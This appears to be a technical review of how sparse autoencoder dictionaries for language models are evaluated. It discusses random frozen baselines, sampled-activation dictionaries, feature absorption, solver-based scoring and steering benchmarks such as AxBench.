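|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

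The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The probing score is the Frozen Decoder's, and the editing score is the Soft-Frozen Decoder's. The interpretability score also appears to be the Soft-Frozen Decoder's, although the body of the paper gives it as 0.88. No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every metric. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best on editing but was 12.6 points behind the trained SAE in probing with five features, and the Frozen Decoder was far behind on editing.

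For the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features of each SAE and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. With the Frozen Encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Some of the frozen SAEs' features had quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

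On the other two layers, the best baseline explained 8% to 13% less variance than the trained SAE, in relative terms, and scored 2% to 10% lower in probing with one feature. Editing scores on these layers were nearly equal because hardly any of the edits worked, including those with learned features. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it leaves the other facts unchanged, and the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. On Llama, one Frozen Decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485.

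### Three readings of the baselines

Part of the explanation is that sparse probing and automated interpretation don't use the dictionary, as Chanin's test with shuffled atoms showed. The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder both have fully trained encoders, so comparing either with the trained SAE on these metrics only compares two trained encoders. The relevant baseline is the Frozen Encoder, whose probing accuracy was 8 points lower than the trained SAE's with one feature and 12 points lower with five.

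Causal editing uses both the encoder and the decoder, and freezing either one lowered the score. An edit with no effect would score 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, the Frozen Encoder 0.14 above, and the Frozen Decoder about 0.05 to 0.06 above.

The exception is the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which matched the trained SAE at editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its atoms cannot be the true features, since the probability that a given direction lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any of 73,728 random atoms is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct, but the atoms do not need to get so close. Let r be an atom's random starting direction and f a feature's direction. In 2,304 dimensions the two are almost perpendicular, so training can move the atom to

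a = 0.8r + 0.6f

which satisfies the limit and has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random atoms would have a cosine of about 0.09. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore learn a substantial part of every feature, and its editing score is no evidence that random directions are enough.

An observation about ordinary training motivated this baseline. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its atoms had barely moved. After 10%, their cosines with their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. This is further evidence that explained variance is a poor guide to the atoms. It doesn't show that a finished SAE's atoms are still close to random, because the measurements of atom movement cover only the first tenth of training.

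The Frozen Decoder's random dictionaries reached an explained variance of 0.43 to 0.57, which seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that a random dictionary did very poorly with a solver. Another reading is that a trained encoder makes up for bad atoms, but reaching 0.43 requires almost no compensation. For 160 out of 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, s is about 0.69, so choosing atoms by inner product and shrinking the coefficients would explain about 41% of any vector, even pure noise. With 20 atoms, the same calculation gives about 11%. Random dictionaries score fairly well in this experiment largely because they are huge and the codes use many atoms. The rise from 0.43 to 0.57 came from drawing the atoms with the covariance of real activations, so they were no longer independent of the data. Google DeepMind also used a different metric, loss recovered.

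The probing results are better evidence that a trained encoder can compensate for random atoms. With uniformly random vectors, the Frozen Decoder beat the Frozen Encoder by about 3 points when probing with one feature and 4 points with five, so training the encoder made the codes more informative even though the atoms stayed random. Replacing the encoder with a solver on the same frozen atoms and repeating the probing test would show how much of the score depends on the trained encoder.

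Korznikov and colleagues favour another explanation for the probing results: among tens of thousands of random features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. This fits the Frozen Encoder result, where random directions gave 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probing also makes chance correlations easier to find, because it searches the whole dictionary for the most useful feature. A random direction can be weakly related to a text's topic, and so be useful to a probe, without being close to a direction the network uses. If this explanation is right, smaller dictionaries should do worse, as Coates and Ng expected for images. The experiment used 32 atoms per dimension throughout, so it did not test this prediction.

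Interpretable features can also come from the text itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

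The frozen baselines are strong evidence that these scores don't prove an SAE has found the right atoms. They are much weaker evidence that training accomplishes nothing, since scores generally fell when a metric used the random part. The paper's significance tests on Llama fit this. All the baselines explained significantly less variance than trained SAEs, and fully freezing either part significantly lowered editing scores. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did not differ significantly from trained SAEs in probing or editing.

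### The proposed checklist

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who wants to use standard metrics as evidence that a new SAE learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Use the covariance method for the Frozen Decoder and uniform directions for the other two.
2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that supports the claim.
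3. Use several random seeds where possible, to check that the differences are stable.
4. Interpret the difference on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so three baselines add a moderate amount of compute, about a day and a half of processor time per seed. The fourth step is the most useful, as long as the baseline freezes something the metric depends on. For example, beating the Frozen Decoder at sparse probing shows only that the new SAE's encoder is better.

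Random dictionaries can also provide a baseline for measures that use only the atoms. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the similarity of dictionaries from different training runs with the similarity expected between random dictionaries. In some low-compute experiments, the similarity between trained dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random level, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

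### A dictionary of sampled activations

Random patches worked well for Coates and Ng, and the counterpart for a language model is a dictionary made of its own activation vectors. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build one in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. They go through a sample of text and use matching pursuit to try to reconstruct each activation vector from the atoms collected so far. If the squared error is above a chosen threshold, they scale the activation vector to length one and add it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. The method uses no gradient training, and matching pursuit also computes the codes for new inputs.

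ITDA favours vectors that the existing atoms reconstruct badly, so its selection is not random. But each atom is still a whole activation vector, so if the superposition hypothesis is right, it mixes all the features active on one token. In the earlier example with atoms in a plane, ITDA might store (1.3, 0.4), scaled to length one, as an atom. It would then need only one coefficient to perfectly reconstruct any input with the same proportions of features 1 and 2, but it would not represent either feature separately.

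ITDA needed about 1% of the time and data that SAEs do. Its dictionaries reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. This let Leask and colleagues build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card.

On SAEBench's loss-recovered metric, ITDA generally beat ReLU SAEs on two small Pythia models but did worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Its interpretability results were often comparable to those of ReLU SAEs and worse than those of newer designs. Leask and colleagues left out SCR and TPP because those tests rely on assumptions about an SAE's decoder that ITDA doesn't meet. They also urge caution about sparse probing because ITDA's coefficients can be negative.

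Each atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, an atom taken from the word "surprising" responded to expressions of surprise and amazement. But the label can mislead. An atom taken from the word "a" in a passage advertising homework help responded to offers of help, especially with homework, rather than to the word itself. Leask and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often sampled atoms have such clear meanings.

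The labels also let us compare dictionaries without computing new codes. Leask and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' dictionaries as the share of text-and-token pairs that both contain. They used it to match corresponding layers in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points, with 88% accuracy for the small version and 89% for the medium one, compared with 87% and 78% for the best existing method. So a dictionary can carry reliable information about a layer even if none of its atoms is a single feature.

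The SAEBench comparison varies both the dictionary and the way activations are assigned, since the SAEs use learned atoms with a one-pass encoder while ITDA uses sampled atoms with a solver. Solvers usually reconstruct better from the same atoms, so using matching pursuit with the SAEs' dictionaries too would probably widen ITDA's deficit on Gemma and could put it behind ReLU SAEs on Pythia, where it now leads.

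## Can a dictionary be judged without naming an inference procedure?

ITDA's sampled atoms were hard to compare with learned ones because each dictionary came with its own way of computing codes. A definition of dictionary quality that doesn't involve codes would remove this difficulty. The five main candidates are closeness to the true directions, low overlap between atoms, the lowest error at a given sparsity, agreement between training runs, and usefulness for steering.

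The earlier example of dogs and golden retrievers can test most of them. Let p be the direction for "dog" and c the direction for "golden retriever", both of length one and perpendicular to each other, with c present only when p is. If half the dogs in the data are golden retrievers, half the activation vectors are p and half are p + c. Compare two dictionaries:

- the true dictionary, {p, c};
- a merged dictionary, {p, m}, where m = (p + c)/√2.

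The true dictionary needs one atom for p and two for p + c, an average of 1.5. The merged dictionary needs one for either vector, because p + c = √2·m. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, although m is 45 degrees from c.

| Definition of quality | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary MCC | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Largest overlap between atoms | 0 | 0.71 |
| Average atoms needed for zero error | 1.5 | 1.0 |
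| Agreement, if every run learns this dictionary | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### Closeness to the true directions

Dictionary MCC gives the right answer here, but it requires knowing p and c. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proposes a similar measure, polysemanticity, which is the average over atoms of one minus the squared cosine with the closest true direction. The merged dictionary scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. But a dictionary that contained p twice would also score 0, despite missing c. Dictionary MCC would fall to 0.5 in that case, because it matches each atom to a different feature.

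For real models, they tested whether SAEBench metrics could stand in for this measure. Letting an SAE use more atoms and make larger errors can't raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity, so they compared pairs of SAEs to check whether each metric improved when both limits were loosened. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, the automated interpretation score worsened in 89% of pairs, and no metric clearly passed. The test is stricter than the theorem justifies, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each setting. Ordinary training doesn't minimise polysemanticity, so even a perfect measure of it could fail the test.

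### Low overlap

Low overlap makes codes easier to recover, and anyone can compute the largest overlap from the atoms alone. But the worst pair may never be active together. Nelson and colleagues therefore look only at atoms that are likely to be active together. For a set S of such atoms, their measure is

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (a_i·a_j)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S. To choose S, they take the atoms with the largest encoder outputs, twice as many as the code may use. This makes the measure more relevant, but it now depends on the encoder.

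The overlap score also doesn't show whether the atoms are correct. On Pythia-160M, which has 768 entries per activation vector, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.183, and an SAE trained to reduce overlap scored 0.114. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.103, which is better than either. Low overlap picks the true dictionary in the dog example only because p and c are perpendicular. If the true features overlapped, a penalty on overlap would push the atoms away from them.

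### The lowest error at a given sparsity

This definition still relies on an inference procedure, an exact search for the best code. The dog example shows that the true dictionary can score worse than the merged one even with a perfect search. With one atom per input, the merged dictionary has no error, while the true dictionary has an average squared error of 0.5.

The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies the L1 objective assuming perfect inference. If two atoms pointing in different directions rebuild a vector, a single atom along that vector can rebuild it with a smaller coefficient sum. With enough atoms, one optimal dictionary therefore has an atom for every data point.

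### Agreement between training runs

Agreement between dictionaries from different training runs can be measured without codes or true directions. Researchers train the same SAE from different random starting weights, match the atoms across runs and average the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE evaluation should report this average. In the paper's synthetic tests, it rose and fell with dictionary MCC.

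The two can still differ widely. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features, dictionary MCC was 0.95 but agreement was 0.77. They attribute the gap to spare capacity, since several atoms can match one feature about equally well and the choice can vary between runs. The averaging probably contributes too, because dictionary MCC counts only the 80 matched atoms while agreement counts all 160. If the 80 matched atoms had an average agreement of 0.95, an average of 0.59 for the other 80 would give 0.77.

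High agreement doesn't prove that atoms are right either. If training reliably finds the merged dictionary, every run has the same wrong atom.

Reported agreement between SAEs trained on language models differs considerably. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Song and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with about 16,000 atoms on Pythia-160M. The two groups measured agreement differently. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if its atom and its encoder weights both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE, whereas Song and colleagues averaged the cosines of the atoms alone. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.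 Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the opposite.

Features that appear in only one run can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active, but the feature's cosine similarity with its match in the other run was 0.10. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that each run finds a different part of a larger set of meaningful features.

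Individual atoms can also differ between dictionaries that cover the same region. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each atom reappeared, using a cosine threshold of 0.7. Atoms reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but most reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable atoms affected reconstruction and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms.

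As a group, however, the unstable atoms of one run lay in much the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often span the same region with different axes. The region's effective dimension is 59% to 65% of that of the whole space, so the overlap is less surprising than it would be for a small region. Still, comparing atoms one by one would miss any structure the runs share there.

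### Usefulness for steering

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested steering on groups of related nouns, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". Adding the direction for a general category to Pythia-160M's activations made the model favour that category. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had weaker effects. But adding the direction for a specific member of the category had the same median effect as adding the category's own direction. Steering therefore confirmed that the directions lay in the right subspace, but it didn't identify which one was the atom for the category.

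The merged atom would pass a simple steering test for the same reason. Adding m moves the activation vector by 0.71 along c and 0.71 along p. A researcher who increased the strength by 41% would get the full golden-retriever effect, along with an equally large push towards "dog". Only a test that also measured side effects would reveal the problem. Steering tests also don't detect features that are missing from the dictionary.

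### Do similar dictionaries give similar codes?

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement separately for dictionaries and codes. They trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active per input, and matched the atoms by cosine similarity. To measure code agreement on each input, they divided the number of matched atoms active in both SAEs by the number active in either. They did this once with the SAEs' own encoders and once with OMP on the same dictionaries.

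They compared four designs: TopK, AbsTopK, iSAE and iSAE-ME. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients, unlike TopK. Their own design, iSAE, adds a penalty on overlap to AbsTopK. iSAE-ME keeps this penalty and replaces the one-pass encoder with a five-step one based on LISTA. The synthetic data in the table have random true directions.

| Data and design | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement, own encoder | Code agreement, OMP |
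|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic: AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic: iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic: iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M: TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M: AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M: iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M: iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 (vision): TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
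| DINOv2 (vision): AbsTopK | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 (vision): iSAE | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 (vision): iSAE-ME | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On the synthetic data, the AbsTopK dictionaries were very similar, but their encoders agreed on only about 26 of the 40 active atoms. OMP agreed on about 38, so the encoder was the weak part in this case, and the five-step encoder fixed the problem. TopK did poorly largely because of the test's design, in which half the true coefficients were negative.

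On real activations, more similar dictionaries usually came with more similar codes, but the relationship was loose. Switching from TopK to AbsTopK raised dictionary agreement on Pythia by 0.06 and code agreement by 0.23. On DINOv2, the same change raised dictionary agreement by 0.026 and code agreement by 0.005.

OMP's codes also agreed less than the encoders' in all eight real comparisons. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the trained dictionaries don't determine a unique code well enough for a solver to be consistent. In support of this, the penalty on overlap raised OMP's agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472, although dictionary agreement fell slightly. OMP's codes may also agree less because OMP can't drop an atom once it has chosen it, so a slight difference between two dictionaries can change an early choice and then all the later ones.

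None of this shows that the encoders' codes were more accurate. Two encoders would agree perfectly but be useless if they activated the same 40 matched atoms on every input. Code agreement also depends on the dictionaries, because an atom without a good counterpart in the other SAE counts as a disagreement whenever it is active.

Nelson and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, but the matching experiments in that work compared encoder and decoder weights, not codes, so the table is better evidence on this question.

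### Objection: dictionaries are trained for their encoders

Testing every dictionary with the same solver may be unfair if atoms adapt to the codes their own encoder produces. Suppose that, in the dog example, an encoder represents p + c by a single coefficient of √2 on its second atom. If that atom is m, the reconstruction is exact. If it is the true atom c, the reconstruction is √2·c and the squared error is 1.17, so the wrong atom works better for this encoder. A solver that assigns different coefficients would gain nothing from having m in place of c, and might do worse.

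OMP's poor consistency on real activations would fit this objection. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for a selection of features in a Pythia SAE, the median cosine between an atom and its encoder weights was 0.94. This suggests that the two develop together, which would also fit the objection.

Researchers can measure how much the pairing matters. Using the earlier notation, in which Q(D, I) is the score of dictionary D with inference procedure I, they can compare two dictionaries under two procedures:

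[Q(D₁, I₁) − Q(D₂, I₁)] − [Q(D₁, I₂) − Q(D₂, I₂)]

If the result is near zero, one dictionary's advantage over the other doesn't depend on the procedure. If the two brackets have opposite signs, the ranking reverses, and we can't say which dictionary is better without naming a procedure.

The limited evidence suggests that large differences in quality between dictionaries survive a change of inference procedure, though dictionaries of nearly equal quality could still swap places. In Coates and Ng's image experiments, dictionaries of random patches beat dictionaries of random noise under all four shared encoders, by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points depending on the encoder. Smith's ranking of language-model dictionaries also held when the procedure changed.

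A fairer test would freeze each dictionary and train a new encoder for it, using the same design and training budget for each, so that no dictionary would benefit from having had a better encoder during its original training. Atoms might still carry traces of their first encoder's mistakes, but those traces should lower the score because they are defects for anyone who wants to use the atoms elsewhere.

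### Objection: a feature's meaning comes from when it is active

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, and the encoder determines which passages those are. A dictionary without an encoder has no such labels, and replacing the encoder with a solver could change a feature's label without changing its atom.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that the atom nonetheless largely determines a feature's meaning. They matched features from two training runs and asked a language model to rate the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs whose atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. Both SAEs had ordinary trained encoders, so this doesn't show that descriptions would stay the same if the encoder were replaced.

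Activations can also hide part of what a feature does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Another feature was active on variants of "short", and someone reading its activations would label it as a feature for that word. But its atom also pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with that direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction.

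The contribution affected the model's behaviour. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing the feature no longer had a significant effect if the researchers had already taken the "starts with S" direction out of the atom. The activations alone would not have revealed this role.

In the dog example, different features do badly on the two kinds of score. The merged atom m is active exactly when a golden retriever is present, so its activations get a perfect F1 although its direction is wrong. The atom p has exactly the right direction but is inactive on half of all dogs, so its recall is 0.5. A single score per feature would make it hard to see that both errors have the same cause.

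### Faults that come from the training objective

This pattern is feature absorption, the defect that SAEBench's absorption test measures. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with an SAE trained on four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when the features were independent. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE learned a correct atom for the general feature, but that atom sometimes failed to activate when the feature was present. Its atom for the specific feature merged the two. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs.

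In the dog example, the encoder returns the sparsest exact code and the dictionary makes the codes as sparse as possible, so neither part of the SAE has failed at its task. A perfect solver would still represent p + c by m alone, even with c added to the dictionary as a third atom. Swapping the encoder should therefore not cure this kind of absorption, which is another reason to suspect that the drop to zero in Sun and colleagues' Gemma experiment came from tiny coefficients on the general features.

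The advantage of merging depends partly on how sparsity is measured. If the two features vary in strength, with vectors sp + tc, then the merged dictionary also needs two atoms whenever s and t differ, and its advantage in the number of atoms mostly disappears. Under an L1 penalty, it remains. When s is at least t, the true code costs s + t, while the merged one costs

(s − t) + √2·t ≈ s + 0.41t

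Dorrell proves a more general result for the L1 objective with perfect inference. If one feature is active only when another is, the pair cannot be part of an optimal dictionary unless their directions are identical. Dorrell then tested about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 SAE and found that none broke the optimality condition on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did break it on French, German and computer code, where some features became nested inside others. The lack of nested features in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the network has no nested concepts. These results also mean that whether a dictionary counts as optimal depends on the data as well as the atoms.

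Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello calculate what it costs to keep atoms on the true directions. For perpendicular features that are either on or off, they prove that such a dictionary satisfies

average number of active atoms + average squared error = average number of active features

In the dog example, the right-hand side is 1.5. The true dictionary can use 1.5 atoms with no error, or one atom with an error of 0.5, but it cannot match the merged dictionary, which uses one atom with no error. The paper also shows when merging reduces error in an SAE with too few atoms. With three features and two atoms, replacing the atom for feature j with a mixture of i and j lowers the error if j occurs with i more often than without it, so better optimisation would make the atoms less accurate.

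Zhang and colleagues describe a different outcome, in which a general atom replaces several specific ones. Their specific atoms are already mixtures, v + αr_i, where v is the general direction and r_i is what distinguishes each case. If k of them are active at once, using v alone saves k − 1 atoms but leaves a squared error of α²k. With a penalty of λ per active atom, v alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

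For k = 3 and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. For k = 1, no penalty is high enough, so the specific atom remains in the dog example. The formula compares only these two dictionaries, and neither has a separate atom for each underlying direction. TopK SAEs trained on the synthetic data switched between the two dictionaries near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

These problems arise because the sparsity penalty treats features as independent. In the dog example, it adds a separate penalty for "dog" even when "golden retriever" already implies it. Without that extra penalty, the true and merged dictionaries would both score 1.0.

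In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues made a similar argument about image patches. The standard objective doesn't change if someone shuffles the patches along with their codes, so it doesn't favor an atom that covers a whole tree over one that covers scattered pieces of it. They argue that this fragments visual concepts, splitting one object among several atoms and leaving holes in each atom's activation map.

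The neighbour terms improved recovery, usually at the expense of reconstruction. On synthetic data, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with these terms had higher dictionary MCC and F1 but lower explained variance in every comparison. JumpReLU SAEs improved on reconstruction too, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. A control with the same architecture but without the neighbour terms had F1 up to 6.9 percentage points lower, which separates the effect of the objective from that of the new encoder. On DINOv2, the best feature for each labelled type of object or region became a better detector. For TopK, its F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of what a linear probe achieved.

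On synthetic data, researchers can check whether the objective is the problem by computing its value for the true dictionary, with codes from a converged solver, and comparing this with its value for the learned dictionary. If the true dictionary scores better, training missed a better solution. If the learned one scores better, as the merged dictionary does in the dog example (an average L1 penalty of 1.21 against 1.5), improving the encoder or the optimiser will not recover the true features.

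## What would a benchmark with separate scores report, and what would it change?

A benchmark could keep its present tests and run each one on several sets of codes for the same SAE dictionary. This would separate how well the dictionary can perform from how well the encoder uses it, without checking the SAE against the language model's true features, which researchers can't do.

### A protocol

For every SAE, the benchmark would report:

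1. its score with its own encoder, as benchmarks do now;
2. its dictionary's score with two or three solvers, the same ones for every SAE, at several matched values of L0;
3. its encoder's shortfall, which is the difference in score between the encoder's codes and the best codes found for the same dictionary at the same L0;
4. on synthetic data, dictionary MCC for the atoms, and code MCC, support precision and support recall for the codes.

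The numbers in this example are invented.

| Explained variance (invented) | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Own encoder | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Common solver | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Encoder's shortfall | 0.05 | 0.01 |

B beats A by 0.02 when each uses its own encoder, but loses by 0.02 when both use the common solver. If good reconstruction is the goal, someone who needs codes for every token in real time should choose B, while someone analysing a small data set offline could use A's dictionary with the solver. A's developers would also learn that a new encoder might improve their results more than it would improve B's. To find out how much, they could freeze A's dictionary and train a new one-pass encoder for it. If that encoder reached 0.84, A would be the better choice for real-time use too.

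The benchmark needs more than one solver because the reversal might depend on which solver is used. If both dictionaries scored 0.84 with another solver, neither would have a clear advantage.

To measure the shortfall, evaluators would take the lowest-error code for each input from among the encoder's own code and those from all the solvers. This gives only a lower bound on the shortfall, so an encoder can look better than it is if the available solvers fail to find good codes for its dictionary.

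Mendoza-Smith has already made this kind of comparison between dictionaries whose atoms have only a few non-zero entries and ordinary dictionaries with the same number of learned values. Part of the remaining gap in reconstruction came from the encoder. If he had compared the SAEs using only their own encoders, he would have attributed the whole gap to the dictionary.

A good solver score doesn't show that the atoms are right. Matching pursuit reconstructed SynthSAEBench's data best while learning poor atoms, so the benchmark should also run probing and RAVEL on the solvers' codes. It should include random dictionaries of the same size, to show how much of each score can be achieved without a learned dictionary.

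### Settings that could change the ranking

To match L0, a benchmark should give the solver the same number of atoms as the encoder on each input, or the same total for the batch, because some encoders use more atoms on some inputs than on others. Suppose all features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and that half the inputs contain one feature and half contain three. An encoder that uses two atoms per input on average can reconstruct everything, but a solver limited to two atoms on each input would leave a quarter of the total squared length unexplained, even with the correct dictionary.

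Testing at a single L0 could also favour one dictionary. In Google DeepMind's comparison, the best dictionary for codes with 20 atoms came from an SAE that used 99, so the benchmark should plot scores over a range of L0 values.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an active atom. The matching-pursuit SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained can select the same atom more than once and add up its coefficients, so 25 steps may give fewer than 25 active atoms. The benchmark should count each active atom once, however many steps select it. It should also set coefficients below a stated size to zero before reconstructing the activation vector, so that no method benefits from atoms that the count leaves out.

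A solver that can use negative coefficients has an advantage over a ReLU encoder, which can't. Mendoza-Smith's version of OMP can return them, and his encoders could too in principle but almost never did. Evaluators measuring an encoder's shortfall should hold the solver to the encoder's sign rule. Comparing dictionaries is harder if one SAE learned to use both directions of each atom, because forbidding negative coefficients would remove half of what its dictionary can represent. Evaluators could add the negative of each atom to that dictionary and then require non-negative coefficients for every dictionary, but they should report that this doubles its size.

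The decoder's offset, b′, can also distort the comparison. Both Mendoza-Smith and Barin-Pacela and colleagues subtract it from the activation vector before running their solvers. Otherwise the solver would have to use atoms to rebuild a constant. Subtracting the average activation vector instead can cause another error. If a feature has strength 1 on 10% of inputs and is absent from the rest, subtracting the average changes its strength to 0.9 when it is present and −0.1 when it is absent. A non-negative code can't represent the −0.1, even with the correct atom. The learned offset avoids this, but training fitted it to the encoder's codes. To compare dictionaries, evaluators could refit it to the solver's codes by setting it to the average of x − Dz, rerunning the solver, and repeating both steps until the offset stops changing.

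Before running FISTA, evaluators should scale every atom to length one so that longer atoms don't get a smaller penalty. The same penalty λ can give different values of L0 for different dictionaries, so they should choose λ separately for each dictionary, using data they don't use for the final score. They should then refit the coefficients of the selected atoms so that shrinkage doesn't count against the dictionary.

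FISTA should run until its objective stops improving. It often needs more iterations when atoms overlap strongly, so stopping after a fixed number could lower a dictionary's score only because the solver hadn't converged. Greedy solvers stop after choosing a fixed number of atoms, even if a better combination exists, which is another reason to use more than one kind of solver.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

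*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) separately tested detecting a concept, which requires a good code, and steering towards it, which requires a good direction. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels for SAE features. For each concept, a single SAE feature provided the encoder weights for detection and the atom for steering.

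The detection test used passages that a language model wrote with and without the concept, including some that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, a language model scored each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

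| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction per concept for both detection and steering. Difference in means takes the average activation vector when the concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent.

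A single score would hide the difference between how well a method detects and how well it steers. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection, but steering with its direction worked worse than steering with an SAE's atom.

The SAE results also show that failure can come from the choice of feature, as well as from the dictionary or the encoder. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature whose activations best matched each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same dictionary and encoder. The encoder therefore doesn't explain all of the original low score. But even the higher score was barely above that of a classifier that only counts words.

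*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an input score, based on the text that activates it, and an output score, based on its effect on the text the model generates. It uses both because choosing features by their activations didn't improve steering performance, which fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. Features with high output scores steered better. One feature had a high input score of 0.82 and was strongly active on words like "primary", but steering with it at high strength only made the model repeat "school". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing features only by how well their activations match a behaviour is suboptimal.

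In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering from existing SAEs by changing how they labelled and selected features. They matched features to the tags users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering came close to AxBench's average score of 0.615 for LoRA, a fine-tuning method, though prompting was still better.

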